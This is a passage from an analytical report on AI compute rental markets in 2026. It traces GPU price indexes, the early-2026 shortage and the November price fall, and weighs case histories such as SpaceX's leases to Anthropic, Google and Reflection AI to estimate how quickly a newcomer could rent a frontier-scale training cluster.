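| SemiAnalysis composite index | Hourly average across clouds and marketplaces, with hyperscalers weighted more heavily | SemiAnalysis |
| Ornn index | Prices in completed short-term rentals | Ornn |
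| Platts assessments | Daily prices for four Nvidia chips, on-demand and interruptible | S&P Global |

The composite index also blends in survey results for the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. S&P launched the Platts series on December 1, 2026, according to 吳 (2026) in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, so the series is too new to have a history.

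Changes within one of these series are more reliable than comparisons between two, because joining two series into one line would produce price jumps that never happened. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised price for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, from 36 listings, while an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74. Switching from the first series to the second that week would have shown a 22% fall.

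### From the 2023 shortage to the low of October 2025

The H100 was very scarce in 2023, when startups were raising money to train their own models. Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, recalls that rents started at about $4.70 an hour and went above $8 "if you could get them". SemiAnalysis's survey found that one-year contracts cost around $3 an hour in 2023. The $8 figure is an anecdote and the two prices are for different products, but a buyer in a hurry may have paid more than double the contract price.

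Supply then caught up, and by October 2024 Cheah counted seven resale markets offering H100s for less than $2 an hour. Neoclouds kept opening, and they cared more about keeping their chips in use than about the price. Newer chips also became cheaper to rent. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the B200, a Blackwell chip, fell from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 late that year.

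| Period | Composite index, H100 | On-demand H100 | One-year H100 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | no figure | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
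| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

All the figures in this table come from SemiAnalysis. The $1.70 and $2.35 quoted above are the midpoints of its one-year ranges for October and March.

Most observers expected rental prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips replaced the H100. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* appeared in October 2025, the month prices for one-year contracts reached their low. Forecasts of this market, including current ones, deserve little trust.

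### The sell-out of early 2026

Demand rose first, and SemiAnalysis attributes much of the increase to coding agents and to image and video generation. It notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. Higher costs also limited supply. Memory prices rose sharply in January, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some neoclouds delayed or dropped planned clusters because they no longer expected a good return. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity during January and February.

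SemiAnalysis then tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, which is eight servers. Half the providers it asked were sold out, and most said they had no chips of that generation coming off contract. Customers had already booked all the capacity across the market that was due to open before August to September 2026. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many providers it asked, and it earns money by selling price data and introducing buyers to sellers, so a shortage is good for its business. But it has unusually good contacts and arranges such deals for a living, so it should be able to find eight servers if anyone can.

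However, its statement that on-demand capacity was sold out "across all GPU types" is overstated. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) calculates occupancy as rented capacity divided by listed capacity at the on-demand providers it tracks. Occupancy for the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, was 74% on March 1 and 90% on September 1. About a quarter of the listed A100s were therefore free on March 1, at the height of the shortage. They would not have helped a frontier developer much, since an A100 has about a third of an H100's speed and the reference run would need around a million A100s.

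The composite index for the H100 barely moved while the market sold out. It was $2.82 in January, $2.83 in February and $2.80 in March, but a buyer offering $2.80 would probably have got no chips. The price of one-year contracts rose 38% between October and March, but even in March it was lower than in 2023.

Spot prices reacted much faster. A spot price is usually for immediate use, and on some clouds the provider can take the chips back at short notice. Tunguz reports that the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour on Ornn's index in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity on Amazon's cloud, six times the lowest price for the same chip that season. A buyer willing to pay several times the going rate could therefore get some chips in the spring of 2026, but only in small quantities and with the risk of losing them.

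Offering more money often freed no capacity. SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand chips kept them despite the price increases. AI labs also kept chips off the market by renewing contracts for their old H100 and H200 clusters, some for up to four more years.

Even so, Anthropic made a deal in May, during the shortage, for Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. A survey of neoclouds would have missed those chips because they belonged to SpaceX.

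### The autumn peak and the November fall

Rents kept rising through the summer. In July, Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of its most powerful Nvidia chips by 20%, citing supply and demand, according to the newsletter ARPU. Ornn's B200 index rose by almost half between late August and late November, even after a fall at the end of that period.

The table below shows that fall in dollars. The late November prices come from a report by Cailianshe, a Chinese financial news service, which SpaceX资讯 (2026) carried as *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The peaks are calculated from the percentage declines in the same report. The April prices come from Tunguz, who gives the H200 price only as $1.80 less than the B200 price.

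| Chip | April 2026 | Autumn peak | Late November | Change from peak | Change from April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $3.15 | $7.77 (November 11) | $6.53 | −16% | +107% |
| B200 | $4.95 | $9.95 (November 8) | $9.07 | −9% | +83% |
| B300 | no figure | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | −24% | no figure |

On Ornn's index, rents in late November were still about twice what they had been in spring, when capacity was sold out. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports a smaller rise, using figures from Silicon Data, another price-data company. B200 spot rents in November were 28% above May, while twelve-month contracts were up 22% and 24-month contracts 14%. Part of the difference comes from the later starting month, and the rest probably comes from which rentals each company counts. By either measure, a newcomer would have paid more in November than in spring.

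The November fall was also uneven. In the week to November 28, the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices had stopped rising by December, but Ornn's B200 price was still $8.92 early that month, up from $6.38 three months earlier, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). At such rents, a chip pays for itself in about nine months.

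SpaceX's price cut is the clearest sign that availability improved. In November it lowered the rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what Anthropic and Google paid for much larger quantities. The 25% to 55% scarcity premium that small customers had been paying disappeared within weeks. The new range includes Ornn's price of $10.87 for the B300, so SpaceX seems to have followed the market down rather than undercut it.

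The fall probably has several causes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a report in which SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown" and expected new US limits on remote access by Chinese companies to free chips for American customers. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose, which squeezes the profits of companies that rent chips to sell tokens. Spending on AI had also slowed. Cailianshe's report includes data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Ramp customers' spending on tokens jumped 42% in July, then rose only about 3% in total over the next three months. It picked up again in November.

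Renters have less reason to keep their chips when their margins shrink. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, from early December, brokers describe AI startups quietly trying to sublet capacity. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) adds that one of them is a healthy company with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month. The subletting is a change from the spring, when customers held on to their chips even as prices rose.

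The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply" at the end of November. A newcomer who bought the unsold servers would still need a building with power to run them.

### Prices for large clusters

Elon Musk wrote in late November that rents were falling for fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising, sometimes considerably, for large, intact clusters with fast networks. The investor Gavin Baker says in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise as Smaller Cluster Prices* (2026) that buyers can't find enough systems of 1,024 or more GPUs, even when they offer more than November prices.

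Both men have an interest in high rental prices, since Musk rents out chips and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia. But the claim is plausible. A startup can sublet a few hundred spare chips, and a surplus of these would lower the price of small lots without creating a large cluster. If Musk is right, the scarcity premium has moved from small buyers to large ones, and the indexes that fell in November don't reflect the prices a newcomer would face when renting enough chips to train a frontier model.

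### The 50,000 H200s

One large cluster did come onto the market that month. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. On November 27, the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) noted in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) that neither company had confirmed this.

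An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so the earlier formula applies directly. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a 90-day run works out as follows:

**cost = 50,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $5 = $540 million**

**training FLOP = 50,000 chips × 4e14 per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.5e26**

That is about 15% of a frontier run of 1e27 FLOP. It is roughly seven times GPT-4's training compute and equals Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. So half a billion dollars would buy a run on the scale of a leading model from a year and a half earlier, if the buyer also had the data, the staff and a working training method.

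A patient buyer could get closer to the frontier with the same chips.

| Length of run | 16-bit FLOP | 8-bit FLOP | Rent at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.5e26 | 3.1e26 | $0.54 billion |
| 180 days | 3.1e26 | 6.2e26 | $1.08 billion |
| 270 days | 4.6e26 | 9.2e26 | $1.62 billion |

The 270-day run would nearly reach 1e27 FLOP if 8-bit arithmetic worked throughout. But if it started in early 2027, it would end late that year, when the leaders will probably have moved well past that size.

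The $5 offer is 23% below Ornn's H200 price of $6.53, but most of that gap may be an ordinary discount for a longer contract. In Ornn's August estimates, the hourly price of a one-year H200 contract was 80% of the one-month price, which would reduce $6.53 to $5.24. Ornn's analysts produce these estimates, and nobody has to sell at them. If SpaceX wants a one-year contract, its price is only about 5% below that estimate. If it would accept 90 days, the offer is a real discount and is evidence against Musk's claim that large clusters are becoming more expensive.

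For training, SpaceX's Blackwell chips are cheaper than these H200s. A B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, so SpaceX's Blackwell price of $10–12 an hour comes to $4.00–4.80 per H100e-hour. At that rate, the reference run of 700 million H100e-hours would cost $2.8–3.4 billion, at least twice the $1.4 billion it would cost at Grok 4's $2 per H100e-hour.

Timing is the most encouraging part of the offer for a newcomer. A buyer who decided at the start of December and got the chips by the end of February would have met the three-month deadline without building anything, which would have been hard to imagine in March. But the buyer would have only two-thirteenths of a reference cluster.

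### When a higher bid obtains chips

A buyer can get chips quickly by bidding more if someone has capacity that is not under contract, or that they are free to sublet, and values it at less than the bid. The startups now subletting their spare chips are in this position, as was whoever sold B200 time at $14 in the spring.

When those conditions fail, a higher bid mostly changes who gets capacity first. If customers have booked everything that opens before September, an offer made in April may win capacity in September. If a provider keeps its list price fixed and serves customers in the order they asked, or prefers those who sign for three years, a buyer offering cash for a 90-day rental may not get capacity any sooner. Several rich newcomers bidding at once would raise rents for each other without increasing the number of chips running that quarter.

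The size of the order matters just as much. SemiAnalysis divides the market by contract length. Rentals of under three months are in many cases leftover capacity. Smaller AI companies typically sign for one to three years. The leading labs take most of the four- and five-year contracts, often for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, which is about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s, the successors to the GB200. A reference cluster would be nearly as large as three of the 100-megawatt deals combined, and a newcomer who wants it for 90 days is asking for terms that normally apply to the smallest orders.

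A quote for 64 chips is therefore weak evidence about the price or availability of 300,000. Sixty-four chips fill only eight servers, which any of dozens of providers might have free between customers. A reference cluster is about 5,000 times larger, and in mid-2026 only six known sites could have held one. A large deal is also weak evidence that small orders are easy to fill. Anthropic could rent 220,000 chips in the same spring that SemiAnalysis struggled to find 64, because Anthropic's deal depended on one owner's decision.

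### How far a very large order would move the price

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the number of running chips is fixed for the quarter, so the newcomer can only get capacity that other users give up. How much the price must rise depends on the share of the available pool it takes and on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the others cut their use when the price rises by 1%:

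**new price ÷ old price = (1 − share taken)^(−1 ÷ elasticity)**

The running stock in late 2026 is about 36 million H100e, the middle of the earlier range. Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand, but SemiAnalysis called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" in April, so the table uses an elasticity of 1 for the optimistic case and 0.5 for the pessimistic one. The size of the pool is a guess. The 5% row lies between the 1% and 13% of capacity that would come up for renewal in a quarter under three-year and one-year contracts, and the 2% row represents a tight market like early 2026.

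| Pool of capacity that others could give up | Price multiple for 325,000 H100e | Cost of the reference run | Price multiple for 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| All running chips (36 million) | 1.01–1.02 | $3.1 billion | 1.03–1.06 |
| 5% of them (1.8 million) | 1.2–1.5 | $3.8–4.6 billion | 2.3–5.1 |
| 2% of them (720,000) | 1.8–3.3 | $5.6–10.3 billion | Not available |

The costs start from SpaceX's midpoint of $11 an hour per Blackwell chip, or $4.40 per H100e-hour. The size of the pool of chips open to the highest bidder affects the price far more than the elasticity does. If the pool included every chip in the world, renting a reference cluster would hardly change the price. If it included only 2% of them, the same order could triple the price, and a cluster of a million H100e would be unavailable at any price because it would exceed the pool. The middle row seems the best guess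 for December 2026.

All three rows are optimistic in treating chips in different buildings as interchangeable. A buyer who needs a single cluster has to negotiate with one of a few owners, and the price will depend on what that owner earns from its current tenant.

SpaceX is the most likely of these owners to have spare capacity. The first fixed terms of its contracts with Anthropic end in January and March 2027, and neither side can use the 90-day notice clause before then. In November, Anthropic executives told analysts that the arrangement would end by mid-2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Musk replied that Anthropic wanted to rent much more. If the executives are right and SpaceX doesn't want the chips for itself, something close to a whole reference cluster could become available to rent in 2027. Google, which has also told Musk that it wants more capacity,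 would probably bid for it.

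## Case histories of companies that sought compute quickly

Elon Musk's AI business has been both a buyer and a seller in the quickest large compute deals on record. While it was still xAI, it assembled a cluster of 100,000 chips within months of taking over an empty factory. The business is now part of SpaceX, and since May 2026 it has rented out clusters to Anthropic, Google and the startup Reflection AI. Companies seldom say when they decided to buy, so most of the waits below start from the first public sign of a deal or a building site, which makes them somewhat shorter than the true waits.

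### xAI's first cluster in Memphis

xAI, founded in 2023, rented before it built. Epoch AI lists Oracle as its cloud supplier through at least 2024, and Musk said in July of that year that the company had trained Grok 2 on 24,000 H100s rented from Oracle. xAI then wanted about four times as many. The Information reported that talks with Oracle over a rental worth about $10 billion had ended, partly because Musk wanted the chips sooner than Oracle thought possible. So a company that had just raised $6 billion couldn't rent 100,000 H100s on the schedule it wanted, and installed them itself.

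xAI took 122 days to fill the former Electrolux factory with 100,000 H100s, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The figure is famous, but it is less clear which 122 days it covers. In that account, the cluster came online in July 2024, and Musk announced the start of training on July 22. But he gave the figure in early September, when he said that the team had brought the full cluster online. The 122 days began on March 22 if they ended on July 22, or on May 3 if they ended on September 2.

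Neither start date is likely to be the day xAI decided to buy. An AI chip's processor leaves fabrication about 16 weeks before the chip ships, so the processors in chips that reached Memphis in early July had left fabrication by about the middle of March. Those chips were already well into production by the later start date.

Musk's other companies gave xAI options that startups normally lack. Nvidia staff wrote in a December 2023 memo, obtained by CNBC, that Musk was redirecting 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X, his social media company, and that X's later deliveries would go to Tesla. Those chips may never have gone to Memphis, but the swap shows that Musk could move a large order forward by several months without asking Nvidia for extra chips. Tesla also supplied batteries that smooth sudden swings in a training cluster's power use.

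A lack of grid power would have stopped an ordinary buyer. At 1,453 watts each, 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts before cooling. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, did not approve a 150-megawatt supply for the site until November 2024, two months after Musk declared the cluster complete. Gas turbines on trailers supplied the missing power. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs in spring 2025, and the county issued a permit for 15 that July. A newcomer could rent turbines too, but it would need a county and a regulator willing to tolerate the same approach.

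At the H100's release price, the chips alone would have cost about $3.4 billion. xAI took at least four months, too long to count as short notice, to get a cluster a third the size of today's reference cluster. It also had a building, suppliers and a founder whom Nvidia had known for years. Grok 3, trained on the site, came out in February 2025, nine to eleven months after the effort began.

### Colossus 2 and the 91 days

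SpaceX claims an even faster time for the second site, Colossus 2. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* reports that the company said in its stock market listing filing that it brought the site online in 91 days, and compared this with about two years for an ordinary 100-megawatt site on empty land.

Satellite records show a much longer time, almost eight months from the first visible work to the first large block of capacity. The 91 days may run from the arrival of the first equipment, or from another point well into the project. The comparison with empty land also overstates SpaceX's speed, since all three of its large buildings in the Memphis area existed before it arrived. For a newcomer, eight months is a more realistic plan for this kind of project, and would still be an excellent result.

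Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the filing put the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, a quarter of the industry's usual cost, and suggests that SpaceX could earn back its spending in under a month. That figure can only cover the building and its power and cooling. Epoch AI's cost model puts those at $12 million per megawatt, which fits the claimed fourfold saving, and adds another $26 million per megawatt for the computers and network. Using SpaceX's figure for construction and Epoch's for the computers and network, the first 280,000 H100e at Colossus 2 would have cost around $0.6 billion and $6 billion respectively. Saving three-quarters of the construction cost would therefore reduce the total by only about a quarter.

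The later growth was expensive. Hawkins, a journalist at The Verge, reports that capital spending by SpaceX's AI division was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

Even SpaceX misses its targets. In September, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) described Musk's plan to have more than a million GPUs running at Colossus 2 by the end of the year. Epoch AI's latest estimate for the site is 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, or about 590,000 Blackwell chips. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) mentions that in October SpaceX was offering employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments at the Memphis and Southaven sites, so it may also have been short of staff.

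### Anthropic rents from a rival

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had plenty of money but too few chips. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for capacity after demand for Anthropic's coding and office products surprised the company. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity.

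The announcement gave no price. SpaceX disclosed the terms two weeks later in its first public filing, which Willison (2026) quotes. The fee was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, reduced in May and June while the capacity came online, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The capacity now included part of Colossus 2. In its final prospectus of June 12, SpaceX put the total at about 325,000 GPUs and added that neither side could give notice in the first three months.

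The deal has since grown much larger. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's prospectus with the one Anthropic filed in October.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total, with terms running into 2029 | $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
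| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, under two agreements |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and the end of May 2027 |

Anthropic will pay the large totals only if both companies stay to the end of the agreement. It is bound to pay for only a matter of months. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

The filings count GPUs, so the H100e figures have to come from elsewhere. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100e. The June terms added roughly 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, and The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* relays a statement by Anthropic's Tom Brown that the chips there would be GB200s, which makes them worth another 266,000 H100e. With 730 hours in a month, the price comes to:

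**$1.25 billion ÷ (566,000 H100e × 730 hours) ≈ $3.00 per H100e-hour**

That was about a quarter more than the typical one-year contract price for an H100 in April, when almost none were left to rent. At $3.00, the reference run would cost $2.1 billion. Anthropic therefore paid a fairly modest scarcity premium for something much rarer than a few spare servers, without a multi-year commitment.

The October terms are harder to convert into a number of chips. If Anthropic is renting Blackwell chips at $11 an hour, the middle of the range SpaceX charges its large customers, the added $1.85 billion a month covers about 230,000 chips and brings Anthropic's total to about 1.1 million H100e. Anthropic expects to have all of this capacity in December.

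Anthropic's deal is the best evidence that a company can get a frontier-scale cluster in under three months. Anthropic had its first chips within weeks of the announcement and the whole June allocation by about July. The length of the negotiations is unknown, but demand had only taken off that winter, so the whole process probably took no more than a few months.

Anthropic also had advantages that a newcomer with as much money would lack. Its sales were growing so fast that SpaceX could be confident of payment. It could also use almost any chip SpaceX had available. Forlini describes software that distributes Anthropic's work among Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips. Anthropic says this software took "years of significant investment" to build. According to The Deep Dive, Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly for inference, so it didn't need 325,000 chips to work as one machine.

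*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute costs at 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. It also notes that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, close to the $5.03 billion SpaceX received from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Neither company has said that these are the same payments. If they are, nearly all of Anthropic's short-term compute came from one seller, and the $5.0 billion is poor evidence of a wider market where a rich buyer can get capacity whenever it wants.

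### Why Colossus 1 was free

In its filing, SpaceX called the deal a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". That description doesn't explain why an AI developer had 220,000 unused GPUs during the worst shortage in years.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's explanation, published in June. SpaceX had tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, but ran into delays in passing data between them (latency). Colossus 1 also had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips. Mixing generations slows training because all the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin, so the faster ones wait for the slower ones. SpaceX's newer buildings use only Blackwell chips.

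Constantin's headline that SpaceX "couldn't make the data centre work for Grok" is too strong, because Grok 4, still the largest training run with a reasonably firm estimate, used this cluster in 2025. The trouble seems to have started when SpaceX wanted something larger than Colossus 1 alone. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because a signal crosses ten miles of optical fibre in under a tenth of a millisecond. Old network equipment and mismatched chips are more likely causes.

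SpaceX may also have had too few people to use the site, and so no need for two enormous clusters. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) reports that the team responsible for the main stage of training had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five by mid-May, and that most of xAI's founders had left.

A newcomer could use a cluster that its owner considers second-rate to train a model of Grok 4's size, and perhaps a frontier model given more time. But nobody could have planned on finding Colossus 1, which was available because of an unusual combination of technical problems, departures and a replacement site that had just opened.

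### Google's lease and the question of renewal

Google followed on June 5. 虎嗅网, citing Reuters, reports that Google will pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, with a lower fee while SpaceX brings the capacity online. The full fee comes to $11.46 per GPU-hour, more than twice what Anthropic was paying per GPU under its June terms. Newer chips probably account for most of the difference. If Google's GPUs are all GB200s, it is getting about 278,000 H100e at $4.53 per H100e-hour, still about 50% more than Anthropic's price a month earlier.

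Google already owned more AI compute than anyone else when it agreed to pay a competitor $30 billion for additional capacity, which would still take up to four months to arrive in full.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX now depends on renting compute for more than half of its revenue. At full price, its leases to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI come to $4.17 billion a month, while its total revenue averaged $4.86 billion a month in the third quarter. SpaceX therefore has strong reasons to find new tenants when one leaves.

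Anthropic's executives told analysts that the company will leave SpaceX by mid-2027, but Musk says it will rent more. Mid-2027 is when the leases would end if Anthropic gave notice on the first possible day. Cape Fear Advisors also expect SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops, because it is expensive and easy to leave, and because Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

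But that replacement may be late. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still fall through, for example if a supplier can't find financing, premises or permits, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that sum after September 2027. If its own sites are delayed, Anthropic may have to keep renting from SpaceX, whatever its current plans. Musk has a clear interest in telling possible tenants that demand is strong, and IT之家 reports that he also said SpaceX would be glad to have the chips back. The same article cites a SemiAnalysis note that Anthropic may not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. That would support what the executives said, though those chips are among the oldest in the deal. A newcomer can't count on getting the rest of the capacity before April 2027 at the earliest.

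### Reflection AI, the closest thing to a newcomer

Reflection AI is a better test of what an outsider can do. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it to build open models, which anyone can download. 杨, in *SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议*, reports that Reflection announced a lease at Colossus 2 on June 22, 2026, for $150 million a month. Hürriyet Daily News' *SpaceX inks data center deal with startup Reflection AI* dates first access to July 1, nine days later.

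The number of chips isn't public. At the prices Anthropic and Google agreed to in the preceding weeks, $150 million a month would rent 45,000 to 68,000 H100e, or 14% to 21% of a reference cluster. Running those chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision would give 1.4e26 to 2.1e26 FLOP, about the estimated size of Claude Opus 4's training run in 2025. So in the middle of the shortage, a startup with no large business of its own almost immediately got enough compute to train a model about a year behind the frontier.

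The contract terms matter as much as the chips. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, puts the full value of Reflection's contract with SpaceX at $6.3 billion through 2029, far more than Reflection could pay from its own funds. According to 杨, Reflection was still in talks to raise $2.5 billion. But either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so Reflection may be committed to as little as $450 million, or somewhat more if its lease has an initial fixed period like Anthropic's. By contrast, CoreWeave was asking for three-year terms that spring. A seller that accepts a three-month commitment removes most of the credit problem that otherwise keeps newcomers out.

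Reflection was not a complete outsider, however, because Nvidia had invested in it. Constantin observes that this put Nvidia on both sides of the deal, since it backed Reflection and made SpaceX's chips. An unknown buyer with the same $150 million a month might have waited longer for a reply. SpaceX was also building quickly in June and had room at Colossus 2 for a customer of this size. Nothing in the record shows that SpaceX would have given a startup six times as much compute.

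### A promise of a gigawatt

Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati started in early 2025 after leaving her post as OpenAI's technology chief, has a much larger deal on paper. In March 2026, it and Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia also invested in the company. At a GB200's efficiency, a gigawatt would power about 1.2 million H100e, and the newer chips would provide more, so the agreement covers at least three or four reference clusters.

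The companies aimed to start deployment in early 2027, about ten months after the announcement. They gave no site, price, or date for reaching the full gigawatt. At current costs of roughly $40 billion per gigawatt, the project would cost about twenty times the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised in its first funding round, so somebody else has to own most of the hardware.

The agreement shows that a company about a year old can get a place in the queue for Nvidia's newest chips if Nvidia wants it as a customer. That helps a buyer with a one-year deadline a lot, but it doesn't help a buyer with only three months. The gigawatt in the deal is still an intention, though some people cite it as proof that a startup already has that much capacity.

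Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion within three months and later arranged to use Google's TPUs. Its history shows how fast a famous researcher can raise money, but not how fast the money turned into compute, because the company has not disclosed the number of TPUs.

### Rich companies that ran short

OpenAI had one of the largest compute fleets of any AI developer at the end of 2025, but its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in 2026 that the company was giving up projects because it didn't have enough compute. It ran short even though it had added Google and Amazon as suppliers and was increasing its spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before.

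A shortage of this kind is relative, since OpenAI's compute was still growing about fourfold a year and a company with more good ideas than chips will always drop some of them. Friar also had reason to tell investors that demand exceeded supply. Still, a firm with OpenAI's money and contacts would surely have ended the shortage within a few months if it could have done so at a tolerable price. But OpenAI needed a large addition to an already huge fleet, which is much more than a newcomer seeking one reference cluster needs.

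SpaceX has to wait for new hardware too. secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026) summarises an October filing in which the company agreed to lease about $40 billion of GPUs and related equipment from an entity managed by the investment firm Apollo. The leases begin when the chips reach SpaceX's buildings in the first half of 2027, two to eight months after signing. SpaceX faces this wait even though it takes more chips than almost anyone, has finished sites and can pay in quarterly instalments. A newcomer placing its first order would probably wait at least as long.

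SpaceX's building program could make it easier for the next company to get compute quickly. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) found 3.6 gigawatts of SpaceX capacity under construction in November, enough for about ten reference clusters, and they think its plan for roughly 13 gigawatts in 2027 is possible. SpaceX may fall short of that plan, since it has had trouble meeting much smaller targets on time, and it will presumably offer the best of the new capacity to Google and Anthropic first.

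### The attempts that left no record

These cases can't show how often companies succeed, because failed attempts usually leave no public record. If a startup asks six cloud companies for 50,000 chips and they all tell it to wait until next year, it doesn't announce this. It trains a smaller model, changes its plans, or never gets funded.

Failures to get compute occasionally show up indirectly. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX in May about its dependence on Anthropic, SpaceX answered that it could "easily" move the capacity to other customers because frontier compute was so scarce. SpaceX was arguing that it didn't have to publish the contracts, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But if the statement was even roughly true, other companies would have taken Colossus 1 and didn't get it. Two prospectuses document Anthropic's success, but there is no such record of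 the companies that missed out. xAI's broken-off talks with Oracle are a rare failure that became public, mostly because Musk was involved.

Other companies probably couldn't get enough credit to approach a seller. In October Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies whose only substantial revenue came from AI data centers, and predicted that many neoclouds would collapse. He competes with those neoclouds, so his forecast deserves little weight. But Anthropic's filings describe the same problem from the customer's side, and $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda, a neocloud, no longer applies if Lambda can't secure the lease for its building.

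Some successes are missing too. A private company or government that rented a large cluster would have no duty to announce it, and the seller might list the renter only as an unnamed customer. Including these cases would make a newcomer's chances look better, but this bias is probably the smaller one, because clusters of this size are visible from space and analysts have found named users for all the largest.

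The recorded cases are also less independent than they look. Musk's AI business is the builder in two and the seller in three, so five of the six cases in the table below depend on decisions by one company that is unusually fast and willing to take risks. If xAI had kept its researchers, or if local regulators had blocked its turbines, there might be no example of a frontier-scale cluster changing hands within three months.

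Each of these companies also had advantages besides money. xAI had Musk's standing with Nvidia and a vacated factory. Anthropic had fast-growing sales and found a seller with an idle site. Reflection and Thinking Machines had Nvidia as an investor. There is no close precedent at this scale for a buyer with $5 billion but no reputation and no such backer. Reflection's 45,000 to 68,000 H100e are the best available guide to what that buyer could expect.

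### The cases compared

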